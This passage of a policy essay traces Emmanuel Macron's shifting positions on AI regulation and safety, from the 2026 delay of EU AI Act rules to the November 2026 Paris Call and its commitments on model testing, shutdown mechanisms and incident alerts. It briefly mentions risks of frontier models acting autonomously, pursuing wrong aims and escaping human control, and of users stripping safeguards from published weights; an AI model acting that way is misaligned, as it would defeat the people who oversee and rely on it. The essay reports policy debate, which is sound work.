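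BEUC, the federation of European consumer organisations, sat on the summit's steering committee, and its representative, Agustín Reyna, addressed Macron's dinner guests at the Élysée. Reyna afterwards offered a different diagnosis, writing that a fragmented single market "truly hinders innovation" in Europe and blaming the fragmentation mostly on business practices and national protectionism (BEUC, 2025). He argued that consumer protection helps people trust AI and therefore use it. He answered "plug, baby, plug" with "Enforce, baby, enforce", and wanted more enforcement at European level so that companies and consumers would face the same conditions everywhere.

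Reyna and Macron agree almost completely on fragmentation. A 28th regime and a single enforcer would both replace a patchwork with one system. They disagree about the AI Act's protections, which BEUC wanted enforced. Brian Chen, policy director at the American research group Data & Society, expected "pressures from the US and elsewhere" to weaken the Act, according to Gulf Times' *France, EU promise to cut red tape on tech at AI summit*.

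### The delay of 2026

When Chen said this, a full reassessment of EU rules was "not yet on the table", according to IAPP's *Deregulation, competition take center stage at AI Action Summit*. That had changed by August 2025, when the French and German governments promised to send the Commission a joint proposal for simplifying European law on AI, cybersecurity and data, according to Agence Europe's *Emmanuel Macron and Friedrich Merz reject any foreign interference*.

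On 18 November, at a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin, France and Germany asked for a 12-month delay to the high-risk rules. Le Hénanff, for France, said that the Act came "with too many uncertainties" and that Europe could not risk hindering its companies while the United States and China led the race. Her German counterpart, Karsten Wildberger, went further, saying Europe should "first build the products" and then look carefully at whether they are safe. Armangau and Genovese (2025) quote both ministers in *France and Germany support simplification push for digital rules*.

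The next day, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were not ready. This is a good reason for some delay, since a company can't be sure of meeting a requirement that nobody has spelled out. But the Commission proposed changes to data protection law at the same time, and three NGOs wrote that the plans went "far beyond mere simplification". Members of the European Parliament feared that large American companies would benefit most. Some of those who said they would vote against belonged to Renew, the group that includes Macron's own party.

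Resistance to the AI Act changes had faded by the final vote. Parliament adopted them on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. Member states followed on 29 June, and the new regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have started to apply. The new dates come from the member states' announcement, which the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) republished as *Artificial Intelligence*. The compliance guide *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists the dates that did not change.

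| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on social scoring and other prohibited uses | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency measures for AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
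| National test environments ("sandboxes") | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual deepfakes | none | December 2026 |

Chen's fear partly came true. Until December 2027, people rejected for a job by an algorithm will have to rely on older anti-discrimination and data protection laws. The Act no longer applies directly to industrial machinery, although the Commission can add equivalent safety requirements to the law on machines. But legislators kept the Act's basic structure. They shortened the draft's proposed delay to the rules on AI-generated content, which would have lasted until 2027, and added a new ban after a scandal over fake nude images made with Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. The proposed changes to data protection law were still going through the legislative process in July 2026, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

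### How much of this was Macron's doing?

Macron's calls probably contributed little to the push to simplify European AI regulation, which was already under way. In Budapest in November 2024, three months before the Paris summit, he was one of 27 European leaders who called for a "simplification revolution", following reports on competitiveness by two former Italian prime ministers, Mario Draghi and Enrico Letta. Sweden and Czechia had been asking for a delay to the AI Act for months before France joined them. CADE's *France joins Germany in calling for a one-year pause* notes that Germany had also spoken up before France.

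The timing in Berlin also suggests that Macron did not play a large role. A draft of the Commission's proposal had already leaked, and it included a 16-month delay for stand-alone systems, four months more than Paris and Berlin were requesting. Collymore reports in *Macron and Merz are calling for a 12-month delay* that Macron announced the request himself. But Brandstätter (2025) had already reported that morning, in *12-month delay for EU AI Act's high-risk regime*, that the French minister had made the request, and Macron did not fly in until the afternoon, according to heise online's *Sovereignty Summit*.

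France's support still helped, because a delay needed a majority of member states, which was much easier to find with the two largest in favour. France may also have pressed the Commission in private, before or after the promise of August 2025, which would leave few public traces.

The legislators' changes also do not match his original complaint. In 2023 he wanted Europe to regulate uses of AI and leave the technology alone, but the 2026 law postponed the rules on uses and kept the duties on general-purpose models. The Commission's AI Office took on its full enforcement role on schedule in August 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery. Those duties have not driven out Mistral, the company he had most reason to worry about. Half a year after they began to apply, Macron was boasting abroad that it was worth €12 billion.

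### "A safe space"

He did so in New Delhi on 19 February 2026, at the next summit in the series, which Modi hosted. He told the audience that, contrary to what "some misinformed friends" had been saying, "Europe is not blindly focused on regulation". He called it "a safe space" that also welcomed inventors and investors, and predicted that such places would come out ahead in the end, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-HE Emmanuel Macron* (2026). He did not name the friends, but Free Malaysia Today's *Macron tells AI summit he's determined to 'shape rules' with allies* reported the remark alongside Vance's warning in Paris a year earlier.

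Macron had described European rules as a handicap in Toulouse, but he was now presenting them as an attraction, partly because he was courting India as a partner. He told students in India that the two countries were "ready to put regulations" on AI, according to Reuters' *Macron talks sustainable AI and partnership with India* (2026). In his speech he asked for "appropriate rules to prevent abuse".

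Macron remained wary of the word "regulation", however. He wanted India to join France in banning children under 15 from social networks. Such a ban is a form of regulation, but he told the summit that protecting children was not regulation but "civilization".

Macron may be right that safe places win in the long run, and three years of argument about the AI Act have produced little evidence either way. But a safe place needs rules that are in force, and while he was praising Europe's safety in New Delhi, negotiators in Brussels were working on his government's request to delay the rules for AI that helps decide who gets a job or a loan.

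## What Macron has said about AI risk and safety

Early in his presidency, Macron had different worries about AI from the abuses he wanted to prevent in New Delhi. In March 2018, as he launched the national AI strategy, he gave an interview to the American magazine WIRED. His main argument was that a country without its own AI would have to live with other people's decisions about privacy and freedom. American companies were making private choices that affected everyone's values, he said, and China's government had values that France did not share.

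He also talked about jobs, and saw his role as retraining people rather than blocking the change. He said AI could "totally jeopardize democracy" and gave the example of the algorithm that helped allocate French university places, which many people saw as a black box. He was "dead against" weapons that kill without a human decision, because nobody would be responsible for the death. The risks he raised did not include cyberattacks or loss of control over advanced models, but he was speaking more than four years before ChatGPT was released.

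Dependence was still Macron's main theme in February 2025. Shortly before the Paris summit, he told CNN that Europe was not in the AI race and risked becoming a mere consumer of the technology, with no say in its direction. In an interview with France 2 and the Indian channel Firstpost on 9 February, he gave intellectual property as an example of what rules should protect. He said little in either interview about the catastrophic harm that his government had acknowledged at Bletchley. He came closer to it on 11 February, when he warned governments about AI for "mass control or destruction", although that phrase better describes deliberate use by states than an accident.

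### The dispute over the 2025 summit

On the summit's last day Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published a statement that thanked France for its efforts but called the summit a "missed opportunity". He expected AI systems to match a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. He wanted governments to keep democracies ahead of authoritarian states, prepare for upheaval in the labour market, and address security dangers, including AI systems that help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or act on their own in harmful ways.

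Like Amodei, Yoshua Bengio said that the summit had missed its chance to take the risks of frontier models seriously. Bengio is the Canadian computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety that governments commissioned at Bletchley. A sceptic could suspect that talk of danger benefits Amodei's company, which sells frontier models and can afford heavy safety work, but that suspicion does not apply to Bengio.

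The columnist Parmy Olson was harsher in *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough*. She wrote that the declaration "does almost nothing to help make the technology safer" and that readers "had to squint" to find anything about safety in its 799 words. She thought the summit's change of name showed that safety was no longer the priority, and complained that Macron had used the event to promote the €109 billion and French tech.

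The French side had a serious counterargument that many of the governments at the Grand Palais could reasonably care more about access to AI, and about deepfakes and job losses that were already happening, than about misuse and loss of control. Pouget (2024), in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, had described how Bletchley, with strong American support, set the tone for the global discussion by focusing on those two risks.

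This is an argument for a wider agenda, but it does not explain why the part on frontier models was so thin. The summit was large enough to cover both subjects, so the critics were right about the declaration. Pouget had also warned that Paris "first must hone its alternative vision", and its vision on safety was still vague when the summit ended.

### INESIA

The French could also point to INESIA, the national institute for the evaluation and security of AI, which was not part of the declaration. It brings together four existing public bodies: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a government team that analyses digital platforms. The prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security steers it with the economy ministry's directorate for enterprises. INESIA's tasks are to analyse risks to national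 security, support the regulators who apply AI law, and test the performance and reliability of models.

Olson's "almost nothing" is therefore too strong as a judgement of France, though perhaps not of the text she was writing about. INESIA did not have to start from nothing, because LNE had tested products for decades and ANSSI knew about cyberattacks. But the government created no new legal entity for it, and its founding did not oblige developers to hand over models before release. Amodei and Bengio were asking governments to act on what such tests might find, and INESIA could not make that decision for them.

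### From New Delhi to Evian

At the Adopt AI conference on 25 November 2025, Macron said "We have to stop being naïve", meaning that public authorities and industry should support European AI systems, Science|Business reported. In New Delhi in February 2026, he promised to act against the "digital abuse" of children, according to The Guardian's *Macron Defends EU AI Rules and Vows Crackdown on Child ‘Digital Abuse’* (2026). His promise followed incidents in which people used AI to make harmful content aimed at children.

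His language about frontier models changed in June 2026, when France hosted the G7 summit at Evian. The week before, the Trump administration had barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, citing a potential security issue, and the company had taken Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline to comply. SecurityWeek's *French President Urges US to Share Cutting-Edge AI* reports that Macron said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised that frontier models could be dangerous. He also called the ban a "strictly nationalist" reaction and urged the United States not to keep the best AI to itself.

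Europeans had just learned from the episode that Washington could cut them off from a frontier model within days, the dependence Macron had talked about since 2018. But he also accepted the premise of the American decision, that some models are dangerous enough for governments to step in, which was a newer worry for him. He called for the agencies of democratic countries to cooperate on security and cybersecurity to keep advanced AI away from authoritarian regimes. He said France would also invest more in its own AI companies so that it would not fall behind if the cooperation collapsed.

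The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and more than half a dozen others attended the G7's working lunch on AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for an international forum to set "globally accepted standards for testing". Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian company Cohere, summed up the mood as "we need something". The lunch produced no agreed text, but Macron invited many of the same companies back five months later.

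### The autumn of 2026

Other leaders acted before Macron did. On 21 September, alongside the United Nations General Assembly, the office of Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published a call to keep the most advanced AI under human control. Von der Leyen and the leaders of more than 20 countries, including Germany, Spain, the Netherlands and Canada, joined it. They asked for safety tests before release, independent evaluations and more openness from companies, and proposed examining an international oversight mechanism. France did not sign. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* called its absence particularly visible, but cautioned that not signing is different from opposing the principle.

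Two days later, the UN Security Council held a meeting on AI. It was part of a series of events that Puel (2026) presents as unprecedented and that the French foreign minister looks back on in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle*. At the end of the month, American executives met at the White House and signed an accord to police themselves, which Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) called "morally binding".

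On 14 October Macron held a defence council devoted entirely to AI. At these closed meetings, the president decides security matters with senior ministers and military chiefs. Loupia (2026), in *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace*, read the choice as putting AI on a level with nuclear weapons and space. She also pointed out that French companies' cybersecurity duties depended on a law that the Assemblée nationale had still not debated in full session, almost two years after the EU's deadline.

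That same month somebody sabotaged the refrigeration networks of about 700 French shops, spoiling food and starting fires in equipment. France publicly blamed Iran on 9 November, the day of Macron's meeting on AI safety. Macron wrote that day that the risks were something "we have already seen", but he did not say which events he meant. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* reports the sabotage as a separate matter, with no suggestion that the attackers used AI.

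### The Paris Call

Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) had announced the 9 November meeting as a gathering of European practitioners and researchers, but it turned out to be larger. Macron counted about 50 participants, in Paris or by video, and EFE reported in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) that representatives of eight countries took part. Altman, Amodei and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined by video.

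Macron wrote on X that AI was advancing very quickly and posed "real risks to our collective security". He said that developing it had to go together with anticipating and controlling its risks. He also said he had obtained commitments "from everyone" on three priorities: independent and public evaluation of the most advanced models, better sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and responsibility for developers. He did not mention jobs, disinformation or dependence, the subjects he had raised most often before.

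The meeting's declaration, the Paris Call, is more specific than his post. Its signatories make commitments in three areas. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text.

- **Evaluation.** Governments, researchers and developers will set up a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. They single out cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and models that become more autonomous or pursue the wrong aims, "including loss of control". They will publish results that are not sensitive in a standard format and keep them in a shared public repository.
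- **Responsibility.** Developers will disclose what their models can do, where they fail and which risks are known. They will build mechanisms to shut down models "within their control", even during training and internal use. Governments recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders.
- **Alerts.** Signatories will work on sharing information about serious incidents and on classifying them in the same way. Governments will offer confidential channels to whistleblowers, including employees of AI companies.

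The first of these commitments covers most of the security issues that Amodei had asked the 2025 summit to discuss. Bouverot had wanted common standards to replace voluntary promises. The Call is itself a voluntary promise, but it includes a plan for common standards.

The list of signatories changed overnight. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) contains the first version, with a note that the statement remained open to new endorsements.

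| | First list, 9 November | Dutch government's list, 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | The same six, plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom |
| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Synthesia, Sakana AI | The same without Sakana AI |
| Civil society | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, IFRI | None listed |

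Sakana AI, a Japanese company, dropped off the list when Japan's government joined it, so its omission may be an editing slip. The wording also differs slightly. In the Canadian version, the participants see an urgent need for results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add "verification", meaning ways to check that others are doing what they promised, which is the hardest part of any agreement among competitors.

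At least eight of the ten companies had been at the Evian lunch. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Google and Meta, which had also sent people to Evian, did not sign. The United States did not sign either, although its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion. China, Germany, Elon Musk's xAI, and India, Macron's partner in 2025, are also missing, so Macron's "from everyone" was an exaggeration.

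The new text had less support than the summit declaration but more substance. Nine governments signed it, down from 58, but this time companies that build frontier models made written promises. Britain, which had refused to sign the 2025 declaration partly because it did too little on national security, signed the new text within a day. It now wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026).

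### Does the Call have teeth?

CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, immediately objected that the Call has no means of enforcement. More importantly, Stanciuc adds, it contains no shared risk limits. Such a limit would be a level of danger at which every developer agrees to stop, for example when a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. The Call requires companies to be able to shut a model down but doesn't specify when they must do so. In Seoul in 2024, companies had promised to set their own limits, which leaves each of them free to choose a convenient one.

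CeSIA had made a similar complaint about the New Delhi summit in *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraint for AI"). It had also co-organised a workshop there on international red lines, so its criticism of the Call was not automatic opposition to Macron.

The wording of the Call also supports the objection. Developers will support outside testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in keeping with existing practice, which a reluctant company could read as permission to carry on as before. On alerts, the signatories will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The Call has no deadlines or penalties. The promise to shut models down covers only those running on the developer's own computers. Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anybody can run a copy, and several of the signatories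 publish theirs. They acknowledge the risk that users will remove a model's safeguards but promise nothing definite to address it.

In his post, Macron took the opposite view to CeSIA, writing of safety "guaranteed by everyone's commitment". A commitment can have some effect even without penalties. If companies publish test results in one format, customers, journalists and regulators can compare them, and a company that hides its results will stand out. The shutdown promise also covers models in training and internal use, which the public never sees. The AI Act already places binding duties on the same developers in Europe, so safety there does not depend on the Call alone.

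Safety organisations disagree about the Call. Bengio's LawZero and SaferAI signed it, as did AI Safety Connect, which had hosted CeSIA's workshop at its event in India. They evidently thought a weak agreement that included OpenAI and Anthropic was better than none. That is a reasonable bet, but CeSIA has the stronger argument about the current text, which sets no dates or limits, so an outsider could hardly show that a signatory had broken it.

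### Children

Macron was much blunter the next day. He wanted AI banned wherever it threatens children, according to Euronews' *Macron wants AI banned wherever it threatens children* (2026), though its French edition specified a threat to their mental health. The broader ban could cover almost any chatbot, while one based on mental health would need evidence of which products do harm, and to whom.

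Some of that evidence may come from the charter on safer AI for children that the Élysée published the same evening, *Charte d’engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus sûre pour les enfants* (2026). It contains common principles and a joint commitment to independent research, with annexes on how to organise the research, evaluate products and report the results. Macron had also received an expert commission's report on generative AI and vulnerabilities that day (Élysée, *Remise du rapport de la Commission d’experts « IA générative et vulnérabilités »*, 2026).

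A charter of commitments falls well short of a ban, which would require a law, most likely an EU law for products sold across Europe. Such a law is possible, since the EU had added a ban on AI that makes sexual deepfakes only months before. Macron has also been most willing to restrict technology when the subject is children, as he had already shown in New Delhi. He has not called for a ban on any frontier model.

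### A change of view or of emphasis?

In Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), the German news agency dpa described Macron as pushing for tighter regulation. There is a good case that he had changed his mind about the danger. In November 2023 he wanted Europe to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology. Three years later he launched a declaration about the models themselves, with commitments that apply during training, before a model is put to any use. The declaration also mentions loss of control, which is absent from his 2018 and 2025 interviews. However, his own post does not go that far, and as host he is less responsible for a negotiated text than for his own words.

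Macron's position on the remedy has changed much less. In 2023 France, Germany and Italy jointly proposed codes of conduct for the most general AI models instead of detailed legal duties, and the Paris Call looks much like such a code. He could have signed Stubb's declaration in September, which made similar demands, but he waited. The simplest explanation is that he wanted a French initiative that included the companies, but it is also possible that events in October persuaded him. The Call refers approvingly to Stubb's text, so he can hardly have objected to its principle.

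Macron also continued to promote AI development. On 2 December, three weeks after he had asked the leaders of the AI race to be ready to stop their models, the Élysée published a second "Paris call", this one for European technological and industrial leadership and competitiveness. The companies he had gathered that day agreed to work together to "win the AI race", as the headline of Euronews' *Eight European groups agree in Paris to collaborate* (2026) put it.
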